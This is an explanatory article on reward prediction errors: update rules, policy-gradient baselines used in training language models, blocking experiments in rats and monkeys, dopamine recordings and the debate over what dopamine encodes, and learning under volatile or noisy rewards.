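# Reward prediction error and why constant rewards stop driving learning

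## How prediction errors drive learning

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a learner receives and the reward it expected. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of how animals, people and computer programs learn to act from rewards and punishments without being shown the right action. Psychologists use prediction errors to explain conditioning in animals. Neuroscientists use them to interpret the firing of brain cells that release dopamine, and engineers use closely related quantities to train software, including the language models behind chatbots.

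In these theories, the learner changes in proportion to the prediction error, not the reward. A small unexpected reward therefore causes more learning than a large one the learner fully expected, which causes none. So a reward that never varies soon stops driving learning, even though the learner still receives it, and whatever part of the reward still varies determines what the learner learns next.

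"Reward" here means a number, such as millilitres of juice, points in a game, or a mark from an automatic grader. "Expectation" is also a number, which the learner stores and revises. It need not involve a feeling of anticipation.

### The update rule

Nearly all reinforcement learning models share a core, which Bayer and Glimcher (2005), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, set out in plain terms. The learner keeps an estimate of the average reward for each action. After acting, it subtracts that estimate from the reward it got, multiplies the difference by a learning rate between 0 and 1, and adds the result to the old estimate:

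new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

The part in brackets is the reward prediction error. The learning rate is the fraction of the error by which the learner corrects itself.

For example, a learner might start with a reward estimate of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, then get a reward of 1 on each of its first six lever presses except the fifth.

| Press | Estimate before | Reward | Prediction error | Estimate after |
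| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 1 | +0.125 | 0.9375 |
| 5 | 0.9375 | 0 | −0.9375 | 0.469 |
| 6 | 0.469 | 1 | +0.531 | 0.734 |

Over the first four presses, the reward stays the same and the error halves each time. Ten rewards in a row would bring it below 0.001. A smaller learning rate only slows this decline. At a rate of 0.1, an error of about 0.35 remains after ten rewards. In Bayer and Glimcher's example of the end point, an animal predicts that a lever press will bring 1 ml of juice and receives 1 ml, so the error is zero.

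Press 5 shows that a constant reward can maintain behaviour even when it teaches the learner nothing new. Suppose there is a second lever with an estimate of 0.6, and the learner always presses the lever with the higher estimate. At 0.9375, the original lever is the one it presses, and each further reward keeps that estimate high while barely changing it. One missing reward then produces a large negative error, the estimate drops to 0.469, and the learner switches levers.

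The error also depends on what the learner already expects. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* gives the example of a barista who gets a $1 tip from each of two regular customers. One day they come in together, and the barista expects $2 but receives only $1. Each customer's visit has always brought $1, but this time that amount is less than the barista predicted, so the barista will expect less from both of them in future.

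The rule is a form of gradient descent. The same textbook derives it by using the squared prediction error to measure how bad the estimate is, then moving the estimate in the direction that reduces that error. When the prediction is correct, the slope of the squared error is zero, so the estimate stops changing.

The rule stores one average per action and no record of the order in which rewards came, so it misses patterns that depend on order. Bayer and Glimcher describe an environment that rewards an animal on every trial as long as it alternates between two responses. A simple learner of this kind would learn that both responses are often rewarded, but never that the reward depends on alternating between them.

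Many tasks deliver their reward only at the end of a long chain of steps. In these tasks, the learner estimates all the reward still to come, and can compare each estimate with the next without waiting for the end. If a player gives herself a 50% chance of winning a game worth 1 point, and a 70% chance one move later, her prediction error is +0.2, even though she has not yet received any reward. This is called a temporal-difference error, and it equals the reward just received plus the estimate from the new position minus the estimate from the old one.

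### Storing values or adjusting a policy

The lever-presser is a value-based learner. It stores a forecast for each action (the action's "value") and uses the forecasts to choose what to do. A policy-gradient learner instead stores a policy, which is a rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action. After trying an action, it makes that action more likely if the result was good and less likely if it was bad.

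Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, illustrates the difference with rock, paper, scissors. A policy-gradient learner that masters the game plays each move a third of the time. These probabilities would be the same whether the players had a penny or a thousand pounds at stake, so they are not forecasts of winnings. Hayden and Niv, two critics Sripada discusses, conclude that such a learner chooses without calculating value.

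Sripada replies that the learner still adds up the rewards that followed each action and uses the total to set the size and direction of every adjustment, which is the role value is supposed to play. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reach much the same conclusion from the mathematics. They argue that the policy-gradient learner can act without a lasting store of values, but needs a measure of success to learn, which it discards after each round. They add that the immediate reward is a sufficient measure in simple experiments where one choice leads to one payment, but when actions have later consequences, the learner needs the total reward that follows, and using the immediate reward instead will generally produce a worse policy.

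That argument seems right, but a measure of success doesn't give the learner an expectation to compare it with. The most basic policy-gradient rule scales each adjustment by the raw reward, so a reward of 1 makes the learner more likely to repeat whatever it just did, even if it has earned 1 a thousand times before. The value-based learner stops learning under a constant reward because its update subtracts the expected reward from the actual one. To stop as well, the policy-gradient learner needs an expected reward to subtract.

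### Baselines and advantages

The baseline is a reference value subtracted from the reward before the learner uses it, and the remainder is called the advantage. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert (2026) describes the advantage as how much better an action is than the average in the same situation. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves the policy unchanged.

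An advantage is similar to a prediction error, since each is a reward minus a reference, and in some methods the two are nearly identical. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, trains an additional copy of the language model to forecast the reward still to come at each token (a word or piece of a word). Lambert shows that the advantage of choosing a token is then the temporal-difference error of that forecast.

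Two other methods in Lambert's book, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), have the model write several answers to the same prompt and use their average score as the baseline instead of a forecast. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, their average is 0.25, so the successful answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has −0.25. RLOO leaves each answer out of its own average, which gives +1 and −0.33, both a third larger in magnitude. GRPO in its standard form also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores. Neither method uses the model's past results on the prompt, and neither requires training a second network or holding one in memory to make forecasts.

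The lack of a stored forecast matters when all rewards shift by the same amount. If the grader adds a point to every score, the four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 1. Their average rises to 1.25, and the advantages stay at +0.75 and −0.25. A learner with a stored forecast of 0.25 would at first have four positive errors, the largest of them 1.75, and the three failures would count as better than expected until its forecast caught up.

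Prediction errors and advantages also change different things. A prediction error corrects an estimate, so the correction stops once the estimate is right on average. Advantages measured against the group average always sum to zero, but they still change the policy because they are positive for some answers and negative for others. A model that solves a problem one time in four, and predicts that rate accurately, can still learn a lot from the difference between its successes and failures.

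### Three meanings of "constant reward"

People use the phrase "constant reward" for at least three situations, and different things stop in each.

The learner's estimate for a lever that always pays 1 stops changing, but its preferences can keep changing if another lever pays a different amount. Suppose a second lever always pays 0, and a policy-gradient learner presses each lever half the time, using its own average reward as the baseline. The average is 0.5, so every press of the first lever has an advantage of +0.5, no matter how long that lever has paid 1. Once the learner chooses the first lever nine times in ten, the average is 0.9 and the advantage is only 0.1. The advantage shrinks toward zero as the learner stops using the second lever.

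When every action earns the same reward, the learner has no reason to prefer one over another. It can still learn the size of that reward and update its estimates if the reward changes, but nothing systematically shifts its choices toward any action. A policy-gradient learner whose baseline equals the shared reward makes no updates at all. Without a baseline, each try still changes its policy, and these changes cancel only on average.

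The reward may also be the same for every answer that a model sampled for one prompt, which makes those answers a zero-variance group. If the baseline is the group's average score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. This doesn't imply that every possible answer would earn the same reward. Answers that the model could have written but didn't might have scored differently, and the next batch may include one. A different baseline can also produce nonzero advantages from equal scores. If a learned forecast puts the expected score at 0.4 and every sampled answer fails, each answer has an advantage of about −0.4 and the policy still changes.

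### Spread, volatility and noise

Rewards can vary in several ways, and the everyday word "variable" covers all of them.

Reward spread is how much rewards differ among the answers a policy gives to one prompt, measured as a variance or standard deviation. If a teacher marks thirty essays on the same question, the spread is wide when the marks range from 40 to 90 and zero when every essay gets 70.

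Volatility is how fast the average reward of an action changes over time. For example, during months of roadworks, a commuter's typical journey takes 30 minutes in March, 40 in April and 35 in May. Noise is random variation around a stable average. In a quiet month, the same journey takes 28 minutes one day and 34 the next, depending on the traffic lights, but the typical time is still 31 minutes.

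In *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, Piray and Daw (2021) explain why a learner should respond in opposite ways to volatility and to noise (which they call "stochasticity"). Under volatility, old experience goes out of date, so the learner should use a high learning rate to give more weight to the newest outcome. Under noise, a single outcome carries little information, so the learner should use a low learning rate and rely on its accumulated average. The two are hard to tell apart at first because both produce outcomes that do not match the forecast.

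Noise can also make prediction errors persist when the learner has nothing left to learn. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The best possible estimate is 1, but even with that estimate, every press gives an error of +1 or −1. At a learning rate of 0.5, these errors will keep moving the estimate above and below 1 indefinitely. Noise can also create differences between rewards that should be equal. A tired marker may give two equally good essays 62 and 66, and a learner that compares the scores will treat the second essay as better.

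### Proxy rewards

The intended objective is what a designer wants, such as a truthful answer or a pupil who understands fractions, and it is usually hard to measure. Training needs a number, so the designer substitutes a measurable score, called the proxy reward, such as a grader's mark, a test result, or a second model's guess at which answer people would prefer. Lambert calls the reward signal in training from human feedback "at best a proxy objective" and warns that pushing too hard on it leads to over-optimisation, in which the score no longer reflects the goal.

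Subtracting the average score as a baseline cancels any part of a proxy reward that all the answers receive equally, so the model learns only from the parts that differ. A designer who cares about correctness might use a grader that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 for a neat layout. If a model writes four correct answers and two of them are neat, the scores are 1.2, 1.2, 1 and 1. The average is 1.1, so the advantages are +0.1 for the neat answers and −0.1 for the others. The correctness point cancels out, and the update depends only on layout. The advantages would be the same if all four answers were wrong, with scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0.

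## Blocking experiments with rats and monkeys

In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event signals another, for example that a sound signals food. Early theories assumed that closeness in time was enough for this learning, so an animal would learn about any cue that reliably came just before food. But an animal that learns only when its predictions fail would learn nothing about the sound if it already expected the food because of another cue, however often the sound and food occurred together.

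### Kamin's experiment

In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin ran an experiment for which these two ideas predict different results. His rats pressed a lever for food. Now and then he turned on a noise or a light for three minutes and ended it with a brief electric shock. A rat that expects a shock stops pressing, so Kamin used the rate of pressing to measure that expectation. He divided the number of presses during the cue by the total number during the cue and an equal period just before it. A rat that ignores the cue scores 0.5, and one that stops pressing during the cue scores 0.

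| Group | First stage | Second stage | Score for the light alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking | 16 trials of noise, then shock | 8 trials of noise and light together, then shock | 0.45 |
| Comparison | None | 8 trials of noise and light together, then shock | 0.05 |
| Noise only | 24 trials of noise, then shock | None | 0.44 |

The light almost completely stopped the comparison rats from pressing but barely affected the blocking rats, although both groups had been shocked at the end of the light eight times. The blocking rats behaved much like rats that had never seen the light followed by a shock. Their earlier training with the noise had "blocked" learning about the light.

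Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, write that this result ruled out the idea that closeness in time is enough for learning. They add that the animal does learn about the second cue if the experimenter changes the amount of the outcome or its sensory properties when that cue first appears. Psychologists call this unblocking. Increasing the amount produces a positive prediction error, so an error-driven learner should show unblocking in that case. Unblocking by a change of flavour is harder to explain, because the animal gets as much reward as it expected.

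### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the rule that became the standard explanation of blocking. It is the update rule from the previous section, adapted for several cues at once. Each cue has its own strength. The animal's prediction is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, and every cue present changes in response to the same error:

prediction = sum of the strengths of the cues present

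change in each of those strengths = learning rate × (outcome − prediction)

In the full version, more salient cues and outcomes also have a larger effect. We can apply the simple version to Kamin's rats by counting the shock as an outcome of size 1 and using a learning rate of 0.3.

| | Noise | Light | Error on the next trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking group after 16 trials of noise | 0.997 | 0 | 0.003 |
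| Blocking group after 8 more trials with both cues | 0.998 | 0.002 | Below 0.001 |
| Comparison group after 8 trials with both cues | 0.5 | 0.5 | Below 0.001 |

When the blocking group first sees the light, the noise already predicts 0.997 of the shock, so the two cues have only 0.003 left to split. Blocking depends on the cues sharing one error. If each cue's error were calculated from its own strength alone, eight trials would raise the light's strength to 0.94 in both groups, and there would be no blocking.

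The calculation also shows a weakness in the rule, which doesn't specify how strength turns into behaviour. The comparison group's light ends at only half the maximum strength, yet Kamin's comparison rats stopped pressing almost completely. Under the rule, a strength of 0.5 could correspond to nearly any response. As Dudhabhate and Costa note, "associative strength" has no clear definition apart from the responses it is supposed to explain.

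The shared error can also be negative, as it was for the barista whose two regular customers came in together. If two cues each predict a reward of 1 but together bring only 1, then with a learning rate of 0.3, each cue's strength falls to 0.7 after one trial and eventually to 0.5. *Learning to predict*, the textbook chapter that contains the barista example, reports that animals respond less to each cue after this treatment, even though the treatment only added more rewards.

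The same chapter lists results that the rule does not predict. If an experimenter repeatedly presents a tone with no outcome, the animal later learns more slowly that food follows the tone. Under the rule, those early trials should change nothing, because the animal correctly expected no outcome. The rule also leaves the strength of an absent cue unchanged. But if animals first learn about a tone and a light together, and then receive the tone alone with food, their response to the light drops. They seem to infer that the tone, rather than the light, predicted the food. A learner can do this if it tracks how the strengths depend on each other, so that it lowers the light's strength when it sees evidence for the tone.

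### Hidden learning, failed replications and attention

Animals in blocking experiments may have learned about the second cue without showing it. *Learning to predict* cites a 1999 experiment in which Blaisdell and colleagues first produced blocking, then repeatedly presented the first cue without its outcome. The animals stopped responding to the first cue and began responding to the second, which suggests they had already learned about it. However, Peter Holland ran similar experiments, also published in 1999, and found no such effect.

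Maes and colleagues (2016) raised a more basic challenge in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*. They reported 15 experiments based on established procedures, none of which produced a statistically significant blocking effect. They suggested that the effect had looked more robust than it was because journals had published the successes while the failures went unpublished.

Fabian Soto replied in 2018 that the kind of stimuli in these experiments could explain the failures, and that modern learning theories predict them. In those theories, an animal can perceive two cues together as partly a new event instead of a simple sum. For example, if only half of a tone's strength carries over when a second tone accompanies it, the animal predicts a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. The remaining error of 0.5 allows the second tone to gain strength.

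Soto's reply is plausible, but it came after the failures, and it implies that blocking occurs only with some stimuli. The fifteen failures are a good reason to doubt that blocking always happens. They are less of a problem for the dopamine experiments below, because those experimenters tested for blocking in their own animals and found it.

Two other theories explain blocking through attention. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals come to ignore a cue that predicts an outcome no better than the other cues present. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that animals pay more attention to a cue when the outcomes after it have recently been surprising, and less when they are predictable. In both theories, what happens on one trial changes how much the animal can learn about the cue on later trials, whereas in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the error changes the cue's strength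 on that same trial.

The theories also differ in whether the sign of the error matters. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a missing reward produces a negative error, which should weaken the cue, and an unexpected extra reward produces a positive error, which should strengthen it. For attention, only the size of the surprise matters, so the two events can have the same effect. Recording the brain's error signal could therefore help distinguish the theories by showing whether it rises after an extra reward and falls after a missing one.

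### Adding time to the rule

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats a trial as a single event and has no representation of what happens within it. Brain cells respond in fractions of a second, so comparing them with a learning rule requires an error for each moment. The temporal-difference error from the previous section provides this, with a discount added:

error = reward + discount × next value − current value

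The values are estimates of the reward still to come, and the discount is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9, juice one step away is worth 0.9 times as much as juice now.

Suppose a picture appears on a screen for two time steps, and then a monkey gets juice worth 1. The learning rate is 0.5, and each error corrects the value of the moment before it. The picture arrives at unpredictable times, so for simplicity we keep the value of waiting for it at 0.

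| Trial | Error when the picture appears | Error halfway through | Error when the juice is due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.45 | +0.5 |
| 3 | +0.20 | +0.45 | +0.25 |
| 4 | +0.41 | +0.34 | +0.13 |
| After many trials | +0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, with the juice missing | +0.81 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial, only the juice is a surprise, and it raises the value of the picture's second half from 0 to 0.5. On the second trial, reaching the second half therefore produces a positive error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which raises the value of the first half. The error moves backwards through the trial in this way until it reaches the moment the picture appears. It stays there because the monkey has no earlier cue for when the picture will come.

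This also explains how a cue can gain value without ever coming before a reward. If a light comes on before the picture and the experimenter leaves out the juice, the picture still produces an error of +0.81, which raises the value of the light. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning, and the Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot produce it, because no reward arrives on those trials. *Learning to predict* notes that the effect is temporary. After enough of these trials, animals learn that the light means the juice will not come.

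### Recordings from dopamine neurons

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. Many of the neurons that release it are in two neighbouring areas of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. In *A neural substrate of prediction and reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared the firing of these neurons in macaque monkeys with the temporal-difference error.

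As Dudhabhate and Costa summarise it, 55 to 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons fired more when an unexpected reward or a reward-predicting cue arrived. Their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived, and it fell when an expected reward failed to come. These responses closely match the errors in the table for the first trial, for a trained monkey, and for a trained monkey whose juice is missing. The changes are brief, and *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* puts the increase at one or two hundred milliseconds.

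The backward movement of the dopamine response took longer to confirm. *Learning to predict* credits Amo and colleagues (2022) with decisive evidence that the response shifts gradually from the reward to the cue during training.

Eshel and colleagues (2015), whose work the same chapter describes, tested whether expecting a reward subtracts from the response to it or divides that response. Suppose a small surprise reward causes 4 extra impulses and a large one causes 10. Expecting the reward would change the responses to 2 and 8 if it subtracts 2, or to 2 and 5 if it halves them. The recordings fitted subtraction, as the definition of a prediction error requires.

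Bayer and Glimcher measured the expectation itself in monkeys that earned a drink by looking at a target during an unmarked time window. Looking late in the window earned a larger drink than looking early, and the window moved about every 100 trials. The researchers recorded 81 neurons and analysed the 50 with enough trials. The firing after a reward matched the size of that reward minus a weighted average of earlier rewards that gave the most weight to the most recent. The update rule produces the same kind of average. At a learning rate of 0.5, the last reward has a weight of 0.5, the one before it 0.25, and the one before that 0.125.

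The neurons responded less as rewards became routine. A reward that came after several failures could raise a neuron's firing to five or six times its resting rate. After a long run of rewarded trials, the same reward caused only a small response.

Bayer and Glimcher found this match only for outcomes that were better than expected. When outcomes were worse, the firing rate did not reflect how much worse. These neurons fire about five times a second at rest, which is less than one impulse in 150 milliseconds, so their firing rate can fall only a little. This mismatch may be a limit of counting impulses in single neurons. Dudhabhate and Costa cite a 2014 study that measured dopamine release in the rat brain and found that the release represented positive and negative errors symmetrically.

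*Learning to predict* reports that dopamine neurons respond more strongly to a reward that follows its cue after a longer delay, even when the animal has learned the delay. This is another mismatch, because in the picture-and-juice table a fully learned reward causes no error however long the wait. A model can reproduce the stronger response if its estimate of elapsed time becomes less precise during long waits, so that it never predicts the exact moment of the reward.

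### The blocking test in monkeys

These recordings don't show whether a neuron responds to a cue because the animal has learned about it or just because the cue has often come before a reward. The two usually occur together. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, separated the two explanations by using Kamin's design while recording from dopamine neurons in two monkeys.

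| Stage | Blocked picture (X) | Control picture (Y) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, then juice | B, then nothing |
| 2 | A and X together, then juice | B and Y together, then juice |
| 3 | X alone, then nothing | Y alone, then nothing |

The monkeys saw X and Y before juice equally often, but only Y came before juice that they had no reason to expect. The researchers also continued to show A with juice and B without it during the second stage, which makes the difference between X and Y as large as possible under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Juice never follows B alone, so B's strength stays near 0 and Y's rises towards 1. A's strength stays near 1, which leaves X's near 0.

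Each picture stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds, and the monkeys got their 0.1 to 0.2 ml of juice whatever they did. The researchers measured learning by how long the monkeys licked the spout in anticipation. Over 400 test trials, the median licking time was 323 milliseconds for Y and zero for X.

The neurons showed a similar difference. Of 85 neurons, 39 responded to Y and not to X, and none responded only to X. Another 16 responded to both and 30 to neither.

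Waelti and colleagues also checked how neurons responded when the juice arrived, since that is when an error should drive learning. Early in the second stage, 19 of 38 neurons responded to the juice after B and Y, where it was a surprise, but only 9 of the 38 responded to it after A and X. In the final stage, leaving out the juice reduced firing in 30 of the 85 neurons after Y but in only one after X. When the researchers unexpectedly gave juice after X, all three neurons they tested responded.

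The researchers concluded that the 16 neurons that responded to both pictures were probably reacting to X's resemblance to rewarded pictures, which would not contradict blocking. Thirteen of these neurons had also responded to B before it had ever come with juice. The explanation also fits the results at the time of the juice, when a missing reward after X almost never caused a drop in firing.

The researchers tested only neurons that responded to free juice, about 75 to 80% of the dopamine neurons they found, so we can infer little from their counts about the rest.

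The dopamine neurons' responses fit the signed error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule better than they fit the attention theories. The neurons fired more for an unexpected reward and less for a missing one, whereas an attention signal based on the size of a surprise would have risen both times. Eye tracking showed that the monkeys looked at all four pictures, including X, so they had not simply failed to notice it. Attention could still play a role, because an animal can look at a cue and learn little about it, and another part of the brain could supply the attention signal.

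### Stimulating dopamine neurons at an expected reward

*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, a 2025 review, points out that recordings cannot show that a signal causes learning. For example, Bayer and Glimcher's monkeys had settled on a simple strategy after long practice. Their choices depended only weakly on the reward prediction error, but their dopamine neurons still computed it.

Optogenetics made a causal test possible. In this technique, researchers add a gene for a light-sensitive protein to one type of neuron, then control those neurons with light from an implanted fibre. *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a 2017 review, describes two such proteins, one that activates dopamine neurons and one that suppresses them.

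In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) used the activating protein in rats. If rats learn nothing about a blocked cue because their dopamine neurons don't fire when the reward arrives, then making those neurons fire at that moment should restore learning.

Over 14 or 15 sessions, the rats learned that a 30-second sound meant they could get sugar water by putting their heads into a port. The researchers then added a flashing light to the sound for four days and kept the sugar the same. A day later, they presented the light alone three times, without sugar, and measured how much more time the rats spent in the port during the light than just before it.

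All the rats had this training, which normally blocks learning about the light. In the main group, one second of laser light activated the dopamine neurons each time sugar arrived during the four days with both cues. One control group received the same laser light but lacked the protein, so the neurons did not respond. The other had the protein but received the laser light between trials.

On the first test trial, the rats stimulated when they received the sugar responded more to the light than the rats without the protein (p = 0.005) or the rats stimulated between trials (p < 0.001). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant. The timing of the dopamine activity mattered, because the rats stimulated between trials had the same working protein but learned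 little about the light.

Stimulation clearly reversed blocking on the first test trial, but the difference between the groups fell just short of significance when averaged over all three trials (p = 0.055). The same researchers had confirmed ordinary blocking in an earlier experiment without stimulation, but there the effect was clear in the three-trial average (p = 0.003) and not on the first trial alone (p = 0.095). The effect of stimulation did change significantly across the three trials (p = 0.009), which supports looking at the first trial separately. But this experiment had no group for which the sugar was naturally surprising, so we can't tell whether stimulation restored all the missing learning or only part of it.

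The same paper's tests of negative errors gave clearer results. After rats had learned that a sound meant sugar, the researchers gave them plain water instead. Control rats soon lost interest in the port, while rats given dopamine stimulation with the water kept going to it (p < 0.001 against each control group). The result was similar when nothing came out of the port. Some of the difference remained the next day, without stimulation. The stimulated rats still responded less than before the sugar stopped, so the artificial signal only partly cancelled the negative error.

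Stimulation might also work as an extra reward. Suppose it adds 0.5 to the value of the sugar. The rat then gets 1.5 when it expected 1, and it learns about the light from the error of +0.5, just as it would if it got more sugar. Steinberg and colleagues tested one version of this idea by pairing stimulation with one of two flavoured sugar solutions. The rats later liked both flavours equally, so stimulation had not made the sugar itself more attractive.

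They also considered whether the rats had learned about stimulation as a separate reward, with its own prediction and error. They thought this unlikely, because blocking itself shows that cues share an error. But stimulation could still count as part of the total reward, with a single shared error. Starting the stimulation in the first stage would test whether it acts as an extra reward or creates an error directly. In the first case, the sound's strength should climb to 1.5, leaving no error when the light appears. In the second, expectation can't cancel the error, so the light should still gain strength.

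Other experiments support a causal role for dopamine, though they do not settle that question. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes monkeys that saw two pictures, one followed by juice and the other by juice plus dopamine stimulation. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to prefer the picture paired with stimulation, and their dopamine neurons responded more strongly to it. Dudhabhate and Costa also report that briefly inhibiting dopamine neurons mimics a negative prediction error.

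### The dispute over what dopamine encodes

Most researchers agree that dopamine often behaves like a reward prediction error, but they disagree about whether that is all it does and whether the resemblance has another explanation.

One difficulty is that the activity of dopamine neurons varies with the brain region they connect to, and in many of them it does not resemble a prediction error at all. Dudhabhate and Costa write that the prediction error pattern is clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum, especially a part of it called the nucleus accumbens.

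Dopamine can rise even when the prediction error should be zero. In 2013, researchers found that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Some took this as a sign of motivation, but Samuel Gershman showed in 2014 that a temporal-difference error can produce the same climb if value rises steeply enough near the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct values for the last four steps are 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and every error between them is zero. If the brain represents the squares of those values instead, the errors grow as the reward gets closer, from about 0.06 to 0.07 to 0.09. The cause of the climbs is still debated. A 2025 paper relates them to the timescale of the environment, and a 2026 preprint attributes them to two processes that jointly control behaviour.

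*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong et al., 2022) proposed a more radical alternative, in which animals learn by looking backwards from a reward. They identify the cue that usually came before it and judge whether that cue preceded rewards more often than chance would explain. A bell that precedes every meal is a poor candidate for a cause if it also rings all day. In this theory, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, and its activity only sometimes looks like a prediction error.

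Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, used mice to compare this backward-looking theory with temporal-difference learning. The mice learned that a cue predicted a reward, then began receiving extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice's licking and dopamine responses to the original cue both fell. When a different cue announced the extra rewards, neither response changed. Temporal-difference learning could reproduce this pattern, which the backward-looking theory failed to predict.

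That reply is strong evidence against the model that Jeong and colleagues proposed. However, the temporal-difference model succeeded only when the researchers chose a suitable description of the time between trials. In the picture-and-juice example, the value of waiting was set to 0. If unannounced rewards raise it to 0.3, the error when the picture appears drops from 0.81 to 0.51, other things being equal. With enough freedom to choose such details, a modeller can fit many results after the fact. Qian and colleagues found that neural networks trained on temporal-difference errors developed similar descriptions by themselves, which partly addresses this problem.

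A third group of researchers accepts that dopamine represents prediction errors but denies that those errors concern only value. Chang, Gardner and colleagues tested this in 2017 with the two kinds of unblocking, giving rats either more reward than they expected or the expected amount in a different but equally valued flavour. Suppressing the brief bursts of dopamine activity prevented learning in both cases. If dopamine represented only errors in value, the change of flavour would have produced no error, and suppressing the bursts should not have affected learning.

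*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three further experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned about cues, with and without rewards. A model-free learner stores only how good each cue is, not what follows it. In all three, stimulation led the rats to link the cues to the events after them without making the cues themselves valuable.

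These results change how to read Steinberg and colleagues' unblocking experiment. Their rats might have gone to the port because the light had become valuable or because it made them expect sugar, and we can't tell which from the time they spent in the port.

Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025), in *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors*, review studies of this kind in rats and humans and conclude that dopamine carries much richer information than value alone. Schoenbaum also co-wrote the flavour experiment, so the review partly assesses his own work. The 2026 history describes the field as probably in transition, with the temporal-difference account facing either major improvement or replacement. Costa, who co-wrote that history, also led a 2025 experiment that reported dopamine errors across several kinds of information.

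The flavour result seems the hardest to reconcile with a single error about value. It also narrows what counts as a constant reward, because a rat that perfectly predicts an unchanged amount of sugar can still learn when the flavour is new.

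## Learning from changing and noisy rewards in people and animals

The calculations so far have used a fixed learning rate, such as 0.3 or 0.5. A fixed rate works badly when rewards fluctuate, because the best rate is high when the average reward is changing (volatility) and low when rewards scatter around a stable average (noise).

### The Kalman filter

Engineers face the same problem in navigation, and one of their solutions is the Kalman filter. It uses the update rule from the first section but recalculates the learning rate before every update. In the form that Piray and Daw use:

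learning rate = (prior uncertainty + volatility) / (prior uncertainty + volatility + noise)

All three quantities are variances, or squared standard deviations. Prior uncertainty describes how far the current estimate is likely to be from the true average, and volatility describes how far that average tends to move from one trial to the next. The formula is optimal if the changes and the noise follow bell curves and the learner knows both variances.

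The commuter from the first section could use it to forecast journey times. Suppose the prior uncertainty is 1 and the volatility is 3, in squared minutes. If the noise is 4, the learning rate is (1 + 3) / (1 + 3 + 4) = 0.5, so a journey that takes ten minutes longer than forecast adds five minutes to the next forecast. If the noise is 36, the learning rate is 4/40 = 0.1, and the same delay adds one minute.

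After each journey, the uncertainty also changes to (1 − learning rate) × (prior uncertainty + volatility), so the learning rate changes gradually until it levels off.

| Volatility | Noise | Learning rate at first | Learning rate after many journeys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 36 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.2 | Approaches 0 |

With no volatility, the learning rate goes from 1/5 to 1/6 to 1/7 and keeps falling. In the first section, a lever that gave a reward of 0 or 2 at random kept changing the estimate of a learner with a fixed rate. A learner whose rate falls like this would still get an error of about 1 on every press, but its estimate would settle near the correct value. So a varying reward can also stop driving learning if the learner treats the variation as noise.

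### Human learning rates in volatile tasks

In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007) tested whether people learn faster when rewards are volatile. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, only one of which was correct on each trial. The screen showed how many points each colour was worth if correct, so people only had to learn how likely each colour was to be correct.

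The stable phase lasted 120 trials, and blue was correct on 75% of them. The volatile phase lasted 170 trials. The better colour was correct 80% of the time, but it switched between blue and green every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants started with the stable phase and half with the volatile phase.

The researchers estimated each person's learning rate in each phase by finding the value that best reproduced their choices in the second part of that phase. The rates were higher in the volatile phase (t(17) = 2.91, p < 0.005). They were close to those of a simulated learner that used Bayesian statistics to estimate volatility from the outcomes alone.

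The simulated Bayesian learner predicted people's choices slightly better than models with fixed learning rates. A supplementary table from Behrens and colleagues shows that it predicted 87% of choices, compared with 85% for a model with one learning rate per person and 86% for a model with one per person in each phase. The fixed-rate models had an advantage because they had 18 or 36 learning rates fitted to the data, while the Bayesian learner had none.

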